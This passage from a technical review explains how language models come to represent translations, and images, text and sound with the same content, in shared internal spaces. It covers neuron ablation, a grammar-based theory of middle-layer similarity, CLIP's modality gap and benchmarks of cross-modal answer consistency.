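where each $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activity of one neuron and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds in proportion to it. A neuron that responds to Japanese could therefore push every Japanese sentence in the same direction.

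To find such neurons, they first computed a target for each layer. For entry into the shared space, the target $c$ was the average of the vectors for English sentences and their translations. For the exit, it was the average vector of the language itself. If $h$ is a sentence's vector just before the feed-forward step, a neuron's score is the average over sentences of

$$\cos(h + \alpha_i v_i,\, c) - \cos(h,\, c).$$

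A positive score means that the neuron on its own brings the vector closer to the target. They looked for entry neurons in layers 1 to 20 of Llama-3-8B and for exit neurons in layers 21 to 32.

They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring entry neurons, about 0.2% of the total. For Japanese and Korean, the similarity between a sentence and its English translation fell almost to the level of unrelated pairs. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Random neurons are a weak comparison, because many may contribute little to these sentences. A comparison with equally active neurons would show more clearly whether the entry neurons' direction matters.

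Some of the gap between translations and unrelated pairs remained for Dutch and Italian. Tezuka and Inoue attribute this to the languages' closeness to English, which means their vectors start near the shared space. Related languages also use many of the same neurons. On the overlap measure above, entry neurons scored 0.75 between Dutch and Italian, compared with 0.39 between Japanese and Dutch. Exit neurons scored 0.51 and 0.23 for the same pairs, so the exit from the shared space seems more language-specific than the entry.

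### When sharing appears in training

A model could learn each language separately and connect them later, or it could develop common concepts from the start. In *How LLMs Learn*, an earlier version of the bilingual study, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) examined six checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a 1.8-billion-weight model that learned mainly from English and Japanese. At each checkpoint, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and collected the texts that activated each feature most strongly. They classed a feature as English or Japanese if at least 90% of these texts were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

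Mixed features were common at the start of training, but they responded to apparently random tokens, so counting them alone would have made the untrained model look multilingual. Features for one language then became more frequent, such as one that responded to the word "known" in English sentences. Later the share of mixed features rose again, and these had clear meanings, such as definitions of terms in both languages.

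Körner and colleagues reached a different conclusion from 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM. Concept patching from other languages already worked in the early checkpoints, usually at least as well as the model's normal translation. Patching from English alone did not start working much earlier, which is evidence against a long period of separate concepts for each language. The studies may disagree because EuroLLM's training data included translated texts from the beginning. EuroLLM's checkpoints may also be too far apart to show an early language-specific stage. In the Japanese–English model, language-specific features were already common at step 10,000 of 988,240, about 1% of the way through training. A patch can also succeed while most features are still specific to one language, if enough shared features exist to carry the concept.

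Other studies also found that sharing between languages increases during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked features across checkpoints and found that multilingual models combine features into ones that work across languages. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found neurons that come to represent the same concept in several languages, mostly in the middle layers.

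Translated text may speed this up. In the last 10% of EuroLLM's training, its developers replaced translations centred on English with texts aligned across many languages. Word translation improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Patched answers matched the expected word more often, while the share of synonyms stayed about the same. Körner and colleagues attribute these improvements to the new translations. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4% at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

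### Languages with less data

Sharing is uneven across languages. English made up 50% of EuroLLM's data for most of its training, Spanish and French about 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. Translation accuracy rose with a language's share of the data. When Körner and colleagues patched in a concept, the language of the original word mattered much less than it did without the patch, because the patch bypassed most of the conversion from that language. The output language still mattered, as patching improved results most for English, less for Chinese and least for Russian. A model can therefore have a usable concept but fail to turn it into the right word.

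Similarity between languages seems to matter as well as the amount of data. Swahili, Welsh and Cantonese were all absent from EuroLLM's training data. The model largely failed on Swahili and Welsh but translated Cantonese fairly well, which Körner and colleagues attribute to its similarity to Mandarin. Similarity may also explain why Japanese and Korean sentences did not fully join the others in the middle layers of Llama-3, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout. Patched translations into English were also more often wrong for rare concepts, some of which were almost never translated correctly.

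Languages that share a space remain distinguishable within it, and each can affect how the model represents the others. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages, and measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. In 32 comparisons, the bilingual models placed the concepts differently from matched English-only models, even after the models' representations were aligned. These differences were larger than those between separate English-only runs. Merging languages' representations can also suppress answers specific to one culture, which a later section discusses.

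### One question, different answers

A model with a shared space may still answer a question differently in different languages. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that multilingual models usually reason best in English. According to Dumas and colleagues, a parallel study by Fierro and colleagues found that much, though not necessarily all, of the process of recalling facts in multilingual models is independent of language. The order of steps also differed from translation. The answer's content appeared before its language, so the layers that matter for translating a word may not be the ones that matter for recalling a fact.

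Recall could fail before the model reaches the shared representation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied texts led a model to store facts about a person with the person's name. If a multilingual model stores a fact with the English form of a name, it can retrieve that fact for a question that uses the Russian form only if it connects the two forms in time. A well-known name probably occurs often enough in both languages for the model to learn this connection, but a rare one may not. Without the connection, the model would miss the fact even if the rest of the question had nearly the same representation in both languages.

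A model can also answer a question and its translation differently after their representations have become similar. Suppose "What is the capital of Australia?" produces similar middle-layer vectors in English and in a second language, and what the vectors have in common puts Canberra's final score 1.0 above Sydney's. In English, language-specific associations add 0.5 to Canberra's lead. In the second language, whose texts mention Sydney far more often, they add 1.5 to Sydney's score. Canberra then scores 1.5 higher in English, and Sydney scores 0.5 higher in the second language. A small difference can therefore reverse a close decision even if most of the computation is the same in both languages.

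Activation patching could help separate these cases. A researcher would copy the vector for the name from the English question into the Russian one. If the model then answered correctly in Russian, it had probably failed to connect the Russian name to the stored fact. If the answer stayed wrong, the fault might lie in a later step, or the patch might have left out something the model needed. Word translation is a simpler case. For many language pairs, Körner and colleagues found that a concept taken from other languages led to the right word more often than the original word did, so some of the errors arose before the model formed the shared representation.

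Accuracy alone does not show how much knowledge two languages share. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 60 in Swahili, it could answer anywhere from 40 to 60 correctly in both. An overlap of 60 would mean that it also gets right in English every question it gets right in Swahili, as one would expect if both languages used the same stored facts and Swahili had weaker access to them. If each language had its own unrelated store of facts and all the questions were equally hard, the overlap would be about 48. In practice, widely known facts are easier in every language, which raises the overlap even without sharing. A better test would be to teach the model new facts in one language only and then ask about them in another.

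## A worked theory of two languages that share their deeper structure

Doshi and colleagues explain why translations become similar in the middle layers by assuming that sentences have a hidden tree structure. The upper levels of the tree represent meaning and are the same in every language, while the lower levels represent wording and differ. They built artificial languages with this structure that were simple enough for them to calculate exactly how an ideal predictor would predict the next word. They compared this ideal with transformers trained on the same languages.

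### Two languages from one grammar

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of others. Applying the rules until only words remain produces a sentence, and the steps form a tree. In the example below, every sentence has one of three contents: DOG SLEEP, DOG BARK or CAT SLEEP. The two languages share these contents, but each has its own rules for turning the symbols into words.

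| Shared symbol | English rules | French rules |
|---|---|---|
| DOG | the dog, a hound | le chien, un toutou |
| CAT | the cat, a kitten | le chat, un minou |
| SLEEP | is asleep, lies dozing | est endormi, dort profondément |
| BARK | is barking, makes noise | est bruyant, aboie fort |

The grammar generates a translation pair by selecting a content, such as CAT SLEEP, and expanding it once in each language. One possible pair is "the cat is asleep" and "un minou dort profondément", which have the same content but don't match word for word.

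The languages in the experiments follow the same plan with meaningless symbols and random rules. Doshi and colleagues call the design the multilingual random hierarchy model, after a one-language version from *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). It has four settings: the number of levels $L$, the number of children per symbol $s$, the number of rules per symbol $m$, and the number of symbols per level $v$. The main experiments use $L=4$, $s=2$, $m=4$ and $v=16$, so a sentence has $2^4 = 16$ tokens. A language allows only 64 of the 256 possible pairs of symbols at each level, and each allowed pair has one possible parent.

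Each language has $16 \times 4^{15}$ (about 17 billion) sentences, far too many to memorise. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the four levels between shared and surface rules.

| Shared levels | Surface levels | Possible contents | Wordings of each content, per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 262,144 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,024 | about 17 million |
| 1 | 3 | 64 | about 268 million |

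### Belief propagation

On a tree like this, an algorithm called belief propagation gives the exact probability of each possible next token. It first works upward from the observed words. Every position in the tree gets a list of numbers, called a message, with one number for each symbol that could be there. The number for symbol $b$ measures how well $b$ fits the words below it. With two children per symbol, it is

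$$u(b) = \sum_{b \to a_1 a_2} u_{\text{left}}(a_1)\, u_{\text{right}}(a_2),$$

where the sum runs over the rules for $b$. An observed word has the value 1 for itself and 0 for every other word. For a word that has not appeared yet, all values are equal.

The algorithm then works downward to the position of the next word. For a right-hand child, the message is

$$d(a) = \sum_b \sum_{b \to a' a} d_{\text{parent}}(b)\, u_{\text{left}}(a').$$

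This combines what the rest of the sentence implies about the parent with what the left-hand child contains. At the bottom of the tree, scaling the values of $d$ to add up to 1 gives the probabilities of the next word.

To complete the sentence "the cat is", the algorithm first goes up from "the cat" to CAT, the only match. It then goes down from CAT, which occurs only with SLEEP, so the second half of the sentence must be SLEEP. The only rule for SLEEP that begins with "is" gives "asleep", which therefore has probability 1. After "the dog is", SLEEP and BARK are equally likely, so "asleep" and "barking" each have probability 1/2. For the French "le chat est", the algorithm also goes through CAT and SLEEP, then arrives at "endormi".

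### Why similarity peaks in the middle

With four levels, belief propagation takes three upward and four downward steps. Doshi and colleagues turned these steps into a theoretical network of seven layers, each of which adds the result of one step to the representation. When two of the levels are shared and two are surface levels, the layers compute the following messages.

| Layer | New message | Kind of content |
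|---|---|---|
| 1 | upward, level 1 | specific to one language |
| 2 | upward, level 2 | shared |
| 3 | upward, level 3 | shared |
| 4 | downward, level 3 | shared |
| 5 | downward, level 2 | shared |
| 6 | downward, level 1 | specific to one language |
| 7 | next-token probabilities | specific to one language |

Translations therefore have little similarity in the first layer, become more similar in the middle and diverge again near the output. Even at the peak, the similarity is imperfect because the middle layers also keep messages about wording. For example, if the second half of the sentence means SLEEP, the next word could be "asleep" or "dozing". To choose between them, the network also needs the information that the previous word was "is".

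A network could delete a message after its last use, but transformer layers work by adding to a vector, which makes deletion difficult. The theoretical network matched trained transformers better when it halved each used message at every later layer than when it deleted the message at once.

The trained transformers had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. On 2,048 new translation pairs, both Information Imbalance and the mutual nearest-neighbour score showed the predicted rise and fall. Linear maps also predicted the theoretical network's layers from the transformers' layers, with early layers matching early steps and late layers matching late ones. The transformers therefore contain the messages of belief propagation in roughly the right order, although linear maps can't show that the transformers use these messages.

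### Shared depth and the amount of data

Similarity in the middle layers was highest for the languages with three shared levels and lowest for those with one. It also increased with the number of training sentences, $P$. With little data, the transformers predicted poorly and represented translations with almost no similarity.

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, had calculated how much data a network needs to learn each level of a one-language grammar. Two tokens whose branches meet at level $\ell$ have a correlation of about

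$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - m/v}{v^3\, m^{2\ell-1}}}$$

when each symbol has two children. In a sample of $P$ sentences, random variation in the counts is about $1/(v\sqrt{P})$. A network can detect the correlation only if it exceeds this noise, which requires about

$$P_\ell \approx \frac{v\, m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v}$$

sentences. For $v=16$ and $m=4$, this is about 85 sentences for level 1, 1,400 for level 2, 22,000 for level 3 and 350,000 for level 4. Each further level takes 16 times as much data.

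A network thus learns the grammar from the bottom up, and it can represent translations alike only after it has learned the rules up to the first shared level. By this estimate, it needs about 256 times as much data to reach that point when the languages have three surface levels as when they have one.

The same reasoning applies to a language with little data. Doshi and colleagues kept the total number of sentences fixed and varied the share in that language. The lowest Information Imbalance across layers fell roughly with the inverse square root of the share, so ten times the share cut it to about a third. Earlier measurements of a real multilingual model by Acevedo and colleagues give a weaker relationship, with an exponent of about 0.2 rather than 0.5, so ten times the online presence goes with an imbalance about 63% as large. Online presence is only a rough guide to how much of a language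 the model saw in training.

### Code-switching and alignment

The theoretical network stores the two languages in separate coordinates even at the shared levels, so its representations of translations have similar geometry but are not aligned. To predict the next token in separate English and French texts, a network does not need to encode CAT in the same direction for both languages, provided its later layers can read both versions. This would explain why probes did not transfer well in the transformers trained without mixed-language sentences, even when they were trained on more data.

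Code-switched sentences connect the two languages directly. Doshi and colleagues made these by swapping each language-specific branch of a training sentence for its counterpart in the other language with probability $\epsilon$. In the small grammar, this can turn "the cat is asleep" into "the cat dort profondément". To predict "dort", the network has to combine an English subject with a French verb. If CAT has the same direction in both languages, the network can use one rule for every combination.

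A dataset of $P$ sentences contains an amount of mixed text roughly proportional to $\epsilon P$. If alignment requires a fixed amount of it, then

$$P_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

This rule matched the boundary between networks whose probes transferred and networks whose probes didn't. To use made-up numbers, if 100,000 sentences are enough at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rule gives 1 million at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 10 million at $\epsilon = 0.001$. The rule is an approximation for small $\epsilon$. The exact requirement is inversely proportional to the probability that two neighbouring branches end up in different languages, $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$. This probability is 0.18 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.0198 at $\epsilon = 0.01$, so the exact requirement at $\epsilon = 0.01$ would be about 909,000 sentences.

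At a switching rate of 0.1 per branch, about 34% of sentences contain at least one switch, because a sentence with two surface levels has four branches that can switch.

### Does alignment need mixed text in real languages?

Experiments with real text have given conflicting results on this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, trained models on 100 times as much English as Chinese. When they replaced all documents that mixed the languages with unmixed ones, an alignment score based on parallel sentences fell from 0.66 to 0.43. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens by code-switching inside English documents improved the model's Chinese at least as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text.

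Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a much smaller effect on sentences. They paired English with German, Spanish or French and removed the documents that contained both languages, roughly 2% of the total. In a middle layer, the share of sentences whose nearest match was the correct translation fell only from 93.7% to 92.5%. For single words, it fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. The models also became much worse at translating. Restoring the parallel texts recovered most of the lost translation ability, while restoring the code-switched ones did little.

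European languages share many names and other strings, which could link them without mixed documents, but older experiments suggest that even these links are not essential. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) trained BERT-style models on English plus French, Russian or Chinese, fine-tuned them on an English reasoning task and tested them in the other language. Removing all shared vocabulary lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on average. BERT-style training also replaces some words with random ones, which could come from the other language, creating a crude form of code-switching. The researchers removed this too in a version with separate input and output vectors for each language, and accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

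Alignment therefore doesn't always require mixed text. The artificial languages may need it because the model has spare capacity. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained small BERT models on English and a copy of English with relabelled tokens. The models scored 0.70 at matching words and sentences across the two. The score fell to 0.12 when the languages also had separate position vectors and special tokens, and training no longer replaced some words with random ones. With the same changes, a much larger model scored zero, apparently because it had enough capacity to process each language separately.

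How easily a model can recognise a language may also affect whether it represents two languages alike. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small transformers on invented facts about people, some of which appeared in only one of two artificial languages. All the models recalled these facts almost perfectly in the language in which they had appeared, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Transfer was worse when the language of a sentence was easy to recognise and helped to predict the answer, for example because one language mentioned certain cities more often. Balancing these frequencies improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages. Every token in Doshi and colleagues' languages identifies its language, which may make separate representations especially likely.

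### Layerwise novelty

If middle layers combine shared content with leftover details of wording, removing the details should make translations more similar. Doshi and colleagues do this by subtracting whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer. For a token's vector $h^{(k)}$ at layer $k$, the remainder is

$$r^{(k)} = h^{(k)} - \big(h^{(k-1)} W_k + b_k\big),$$

where $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the matrix and offset that give the best predictions across many tokens. They call this remainder layerwise novelty. If one layer encodes the words "the cat" and the next encodes the same words plus the symbol CAT, the map can predict the words, and what remains is mostly CAT.

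Up to the middle of the network, novelty in the artificial languages was more similar across translations than the full vectors were. In later layers it was less similar, because the subtraction also removed shared content carried forward from earlier layers.

The researchers then tested Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B on English sentences from the European Parliament with Romanian and Polish translations. Novelty had lower Information Imbalance than the full vectors at most layers. Tests with EuroLLM-9B and with German and Finnish translations generally gave similar results, at least in the middle layers. Simply subtracting the previous layer's vector helped less consistently.

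This was a new prediction rather than an explanation of known results, which makes it good evidence for the theory. But the effect doesn't depend on trees or belief propagation, since any network that gradually adds abstract information while keeping the original wording could show it.

### From artificial languages to real ones

The fixed tree affects even the basic prediction that similarity peaks in the middle layers. When every sentence has the same tree, a network can skip most of the downward steps and calculate the next token from all the upward messages at once. Similarity then peaks just before the last layer. Transformers trained without code-switching tended towards this shortcut, and the change to the full procedure came at roughly the amounts of data and mixing at which alignment appeared. Doshi and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 0.1$ for their main experiments because the transformers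 consistently used the full procedure at that value.

They expect real languages to require it because sentences have different trees. To check, they used a grammar from *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) in which each symbol has two or three children. Its sentences have 16 to 81 tokens, and the network has to infer the tree as well as the symbols. Similarity again peaked in the intermediate layers for all three divisions between shared and surface levels.

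Real sentences break other assumptions too. Cagnetta and Wyart acknowledge that natural languages do not use all rules equally often, and that the same words can have more than one structure. Translations in the model also keep the order of the shared parts, whereas Japanese puts the verb at the end. Word order can strongly affect alignment. When Dufter and Schütze reversed every sentence in their relabelled English, the matching score fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

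Trees may also describe short stretches of text better than long ones. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, trained tree-shaped prediction models on simple children's stories. With contexts of up to about eight tokens, these models predicted the next token about as well as is possible, by the best available estimate, but deep transformers did better with longer contexts. Das and colleagues caution that better training methods might close the gap.

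The theory also assumes that languages share their upper levels. It explains how a network trained on prediction would learn to represent that shared structure, but the match with real models is only indirect evidence that the structure exists. Doshi and colleagues suggest that an image and its caption could likewise be two surface forms of one upper tree, but their experiments use only sequences of tokens. Their translation pairs also share all of their upper structure, while a caption usually leaves out much of what the photograph shows.

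## The same content as text, image or sound

A network receives text as tokens, photographs as colour values and recordings as sound-pressure measurements. Each type of input, or modality, therefore usually has its own encoder, a network that turns it into vectors. Developers connect these encoders in two main ways, and neither requires a photograph and its caption to have the same representation.

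### What the two training methods require

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors of length 1. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on matching images and captions, unlike the vision and language models that Huh and colleagues compare, which were trained separately. The contrastive loss falls as CLIP gets better at matching each image in a batch to its caption and each caption to its image.

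A caption therefore only has to be nearer to its own photograph than to the others. CLIP's temperature ends up at 0.01, so a small difference in similarity is enough. Suppose the photograph of the sleeping dog has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with another. The right caption is then $e^{(0.3-0.2)/0.01} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as the wrong one. The loss is almost zero, although the vectors for the photograph and its caption are far from identical.

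The loss even tolerates a systematic separation between images and texts. In a simplified model, let each image have the vector $(a u, b)$ and each text the vector $(a v, -b)$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors that encode the content and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The cosine similarity of an image and a text is then

$$a^2\, u \cdot v - b^2.$$

The term $-b^2$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels when the loss compares candidates. The factor $a^2$ shrinks the differences between candidates, which has the same effect as a higher temperature.

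The other method feeds image vectors into a language model alongside its word vectors. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder for each modality produces vectors that the language model can process, and this shared network does the rest of the computation. The model is trained to predict the next token with the image as part of the context, so training rewards only the right output text. As with text alone, the network could process the two forms separately until just before the output. Some merging does occur, since the semantic hub study also found that the middle layers represent images and sounds near words with matching meanings.

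### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that CLIP keeps images and texts apart. They averaged the vectors of 5,000 photographs and, separately, the vectors of their captions. The two averages were 0.82 apart, on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart. In the simplified model, $2b = 0.82$, so even a photograph and a caption with identical content vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.66. The researchers named this separation the modality gap and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

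Part of the gap exists before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, the average cosine similarity between two inputs was 0.99, and random noise inputs also produced a cone. Nonlinear activation functions seem to be responsible, since simple networks without them showed little of the effect. The direction of the cone depends on the random weights, so two untrained encoders map even the same data into different cones.

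Training then preserves the gap between image and text vectors. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the loss rose at CLIP's own temperature but not at higher ones. Fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 closed the gap or greatly reduced it. In a small simulation, the loss was lower with a gap only when some images were closer to the wrong caption than to the right one.

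A possible reason is that, in the simplified model, separating images from texts reduces the penalty for mistakes, which matters most at low temperatures. If a wrong caption scores 0.1 higher than the right one, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 10. With CLIP's gap, $a^2$ is about 0.83, which reduces the difference to 0.083 and the loss to about 8.3.

Liang and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch to compare the effects of the starting weights and the loss. With ordinary random weights, the gap between image and text vectors grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When they first rotated the text vectors so that the gap was only 0.04, it grew to 0.75. The starting weights therefore affect the gap's final size, but the loss can create a large gap even when there is almost none at the start.

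Contrastive training can separate the vectors of two encoders even when both receive the same modality. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of vectors overlapped at first but separated almost immediately. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also found a gap after removing the other proposed causes, and recommends the name "contrastive gap".

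To reduce the gap, Mager and colleagues use other images, as well as captions, as wrong candidates for an image. In the simplified model, the similarity between two images includes $+b^2$, while the similarity between an image and a text includes $-b^2$. A gap therefore makes wrong images score higher than the right caption, which raises the loss. Fine-tuning CLIP with this change reduced the gap without harming retrieval and improved image classification on all four benchmarks tested.

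### When closing the gap helps

Whether the gap does harm depends on what a system compares. When someone types a query to search a collection of photographs and articles, the gap favours the articles, whatever they are about, because the query is also text. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports that subtracting each modality's average vector from its vectors significantly improved searches of mixed collections. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) links a smaller gap to better clustering by meaning.

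Image classification with CLIP compares a photograph only with text labels, so a uniform gap cancels out. Trying to remove it can then do harm, as Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*. Let $g$ be the average image vector minus the average text vector. Moving each image $x$ to $x - \alpha g$ and each label $t_c$ to $t_c + \alpha g$ changes their score to

$$x \cdot t_c + \alpha\, x \cdot g - \alpha\, g \cdot t_c - \alpha^2 \lVert g \rVert^2.$$

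For a given photograph, only the first and third terms vary between labels. The third doesn't depend on the photograph, so the correction favours the same labels for every photograph. For example, if $g \cdot t_c$ is −0.30 for "dog" and −0.36 for "sofa", then at $\alpha = 0.5$ "sofa" gains 0.03 on "dog". A photograph whose top label was "dog", 0.02 ahead of "sofa", now gets the label "sofa".

Across ten datasets, larger shifts steadily reduced the gap, but accuracy rose only at first and then fell, as predictions concentrated on a few labels. Methods that reduced the gap through training maintained or improved accuracy. But a second paper titled *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that when CLIP was learning new tasks one after another, preserving the original gap helped more than compensating for it.

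### One question in three forms

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 models give the same answer to a question in different modalities. A modality gap in CLIP does not show whether a chatbot does this. The paper used two benchmarks, REST and REST+. REST presents each question as text, as a picture of that text, and as part picture and part text. The questions come from three existing tests of general knowledge, science and maths, plus 150 new algebra puzzles that the models could not have seen in training.

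A model might fail on a picture only because it misreads a word. To limit this, the researchers chose short questions without complex notation and displayed them in large, clear type. They also asked each model to transcribe every picture, and based their main scores on questions where the model had transcribed every letter and digit correctly. The last column below gives the matching score for REST+, which varies the look of the text.

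| Model | Same answer in all three forms (REST) | Failed in at least one form, among questions solved in some form (REST) | Same answer in all versions (REST+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 61.2% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 11.3% |
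| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 5.8% |

Reading errors explain little of the inconsistency on REST, because scores hardly changed when the researchers included misread questions. The form of a question can strongly affect whether a model answers it correctly. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the maths word problems in at least one form, but only 36.7% in all three.

On the three existing tests, most models did best with text. GPT-4o-mini answered 84.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly when they were shown as text and 77.0% when they were shown as pictures. Van Sprang and colleagues' new puzzles only weakly support their conclusion that models are inherently better with text, since nine models solved more puzzles as text and six solved more as pictures. Models may have done better with text on the older tests partly because they were already familiar with that text.

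Asking a model to transcribe the picture before solving the problem did not reliably help. It raised Phi-4's science score by 9.0 percentage points but lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's general-knowledge score by 13.1 points. Increasing model size alone did not remove the inconsistency either. InternVL3 improved from 78.4% with 14 billion weights to 80.8% with 78 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 84.7% with 32 billion to 83.7% with 72 billion.

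The two most consistent models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small models from 2025. Van Sprang and colleagues set GPT-5-mini to minimal reasoning effort and turned off Haiku's extended thinking. The two models' scores may therefore understate how consistent larger and newer models are, especially with more reasoning.

### Resolution, colour and image tokens

REST+ presents each of 1,085 general-knowledge questions as text and as ten pictures. Nine pictures combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth has coloured text. Consistency is lower than on REST partly because up to eleven answers have to agree instead of three.

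Lower resolution affected models in different ways. When resolution fell from 200 to 50 dots per inch, the share of pictures Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed correctly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%, and its consistency fell from 76.3% to 53.6%. Among the pictures it read correctly, its consistency was no worse at the lower resolution, so the overall drop came from reading errors. GPT-5-mini's consistency fell from 84.0% to 75.1% even on pictures it had read correctly.

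In many models, a higher resolution also produces more image tokens, the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model. On correctly read pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 67.3% with about 106 image tokens to 71.9% with 978. It scored 70.0% on the same questions as text, which took about 142 tokens. Only Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better with pictures than with text while using fewer tokens, scoring 81.8% with about 106 image tokens and 80.0% with text. InternVL3 used about 1,600 image tokens at every resolution, roughly ten times as many as for text.

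The font made little difference, usually less than two percentage points. Colour seemed to matter more, as 13 of the 15 models did better with red text than with black. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 86.8% with red and 81.9% with black at the same resolution. But each colour covered only about 180 questions, so scores like these have a standard error of about three points. The red questions may also have been easier, since black text covered the whole set. A fair test would show each question in every colour.

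### Similarity inside the models

Van Sprang and colleagues also examined whether consistent models represent images and text more alike. They gave the open models photographs of 1,000 objects, the objects' names as text, and pictures of the written names. Using each model's best layer, they checked whether each picture's representation was most similar to that of the matching name. Models that matched more pictures to the right names tended to be more consistent on REST.

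This correlation does not show that similar representations cause consistent answers. Models that score well on MMMU, a general test of image understanding, also tend to be more consistent, so overall ability could explain both the similarity and the consistency. The matching score depends only on which name is nearest, however far away it is, so it can be perfect despite a large gap, as CLIP's loss can.

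Cho and Park separate distance that affects the answer from distance that doesn't. They tested three omni models, which accept text, images and sound: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Each question came with four possible answers and either an image or a matching recording. The models gave different answers to the image and the recording on 23% to 70% of the questions, depending on the model and the type of question.

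The researchers trained a linear probe to predict which of the four answers a model would choose, whether right or wrong, from the vector at the position where it answers. Only differences between the four scores matter, so the probe depends on three directions, which Cho and Park call the answer subspace. If there were only one such direction, the first coordinate, an image and a recording with the vectors $(2, 5)$ and $(2, -5)$ would be far apart but lead to the same answer. The vectors $(0.1, 5)$ and $(-0.1, 5)$ would be close together but could lead to different answers.

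A probe could always distinguish images from recordings by the models' vectors, but this fixed difference did not explain why the models sometimes gave different answers to an image and its matching recording. A second probe, using only the parts of the vectors outside the answer subspace, predicted whether the two answers would differ with 66–73% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the average difference between images and recordings changed its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Within the answer subspace, the typical distance between an image and its matching recording was 1.9 to 5.3 times as large when the answers differed as when they agreed.

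Cho and Park then changed the vectors directly. Large shifts within the answer subspace changed 83–100% of the answers. Comparable shifts along the directions the second probe found changed at most 5%, and shifts in random directions had a similarly small effect. The probe's directions therefore help predict disagreement without controlling the answer. They may reflect something else about the questions, such as their difficulty.

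In another test, the researchers used questions on which both modalities led to the same answer and shifted the answer subspace for only one of them. The answers then disagreed in 77–100% of cases, compared with 5–25% when they shifted both. This is partly to be expected, because moving one vector far enough towards a different answer will change that answer. The test shows where in the vector a disagreement takes effect, but not why an image and a recording end up in different places to begin with.

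### Missing content and failures to merge

When a model answers differently for text and images, it has failed to represent equivalent inputs alike only if both forms contain the information needed to answer. REST's algebra puzzles do, since the text and the picture show the same equations. If a model transcribes the picture correctly but solves only the text version, it is treating equivalent inputs differently. If it misreads a blurred picture, some of the content may not have reached the language model, which is closer to the problem of a vision encoder confusing different images.

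A picture of an equation has a colour and a font that the text version lacks, but these should not affect the solution. A photograph, however, can contain relevant details that its caption omits. A model that cannot state those details from the caption alone has not failed to represent equivalent inputs alike. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists such unequal information among the proposed causes of the modality gap, citing work by Schrodi and colleagues. Mager and colleagues' digit experiment shows that a gap can also arise when the information is equal.

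Chess positions allow a cleaner comparison, because a text can state where every piece stands. Van Sprang and colleagues asked six models yes-or-no questions about positions, such as whether the white bishop could capture a black pawn in one move. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% correctly from text and 94.0% from a computer-drawn diagram, but only 61.5% from a photograph of a real board. It gave the same answer in all three forms for 77.5% of the questions, the highest share of any model tested. The researchers report that answers still varied between forms when they checked that a model had understood the position, which suggests that the models don't represent the three forms alike.

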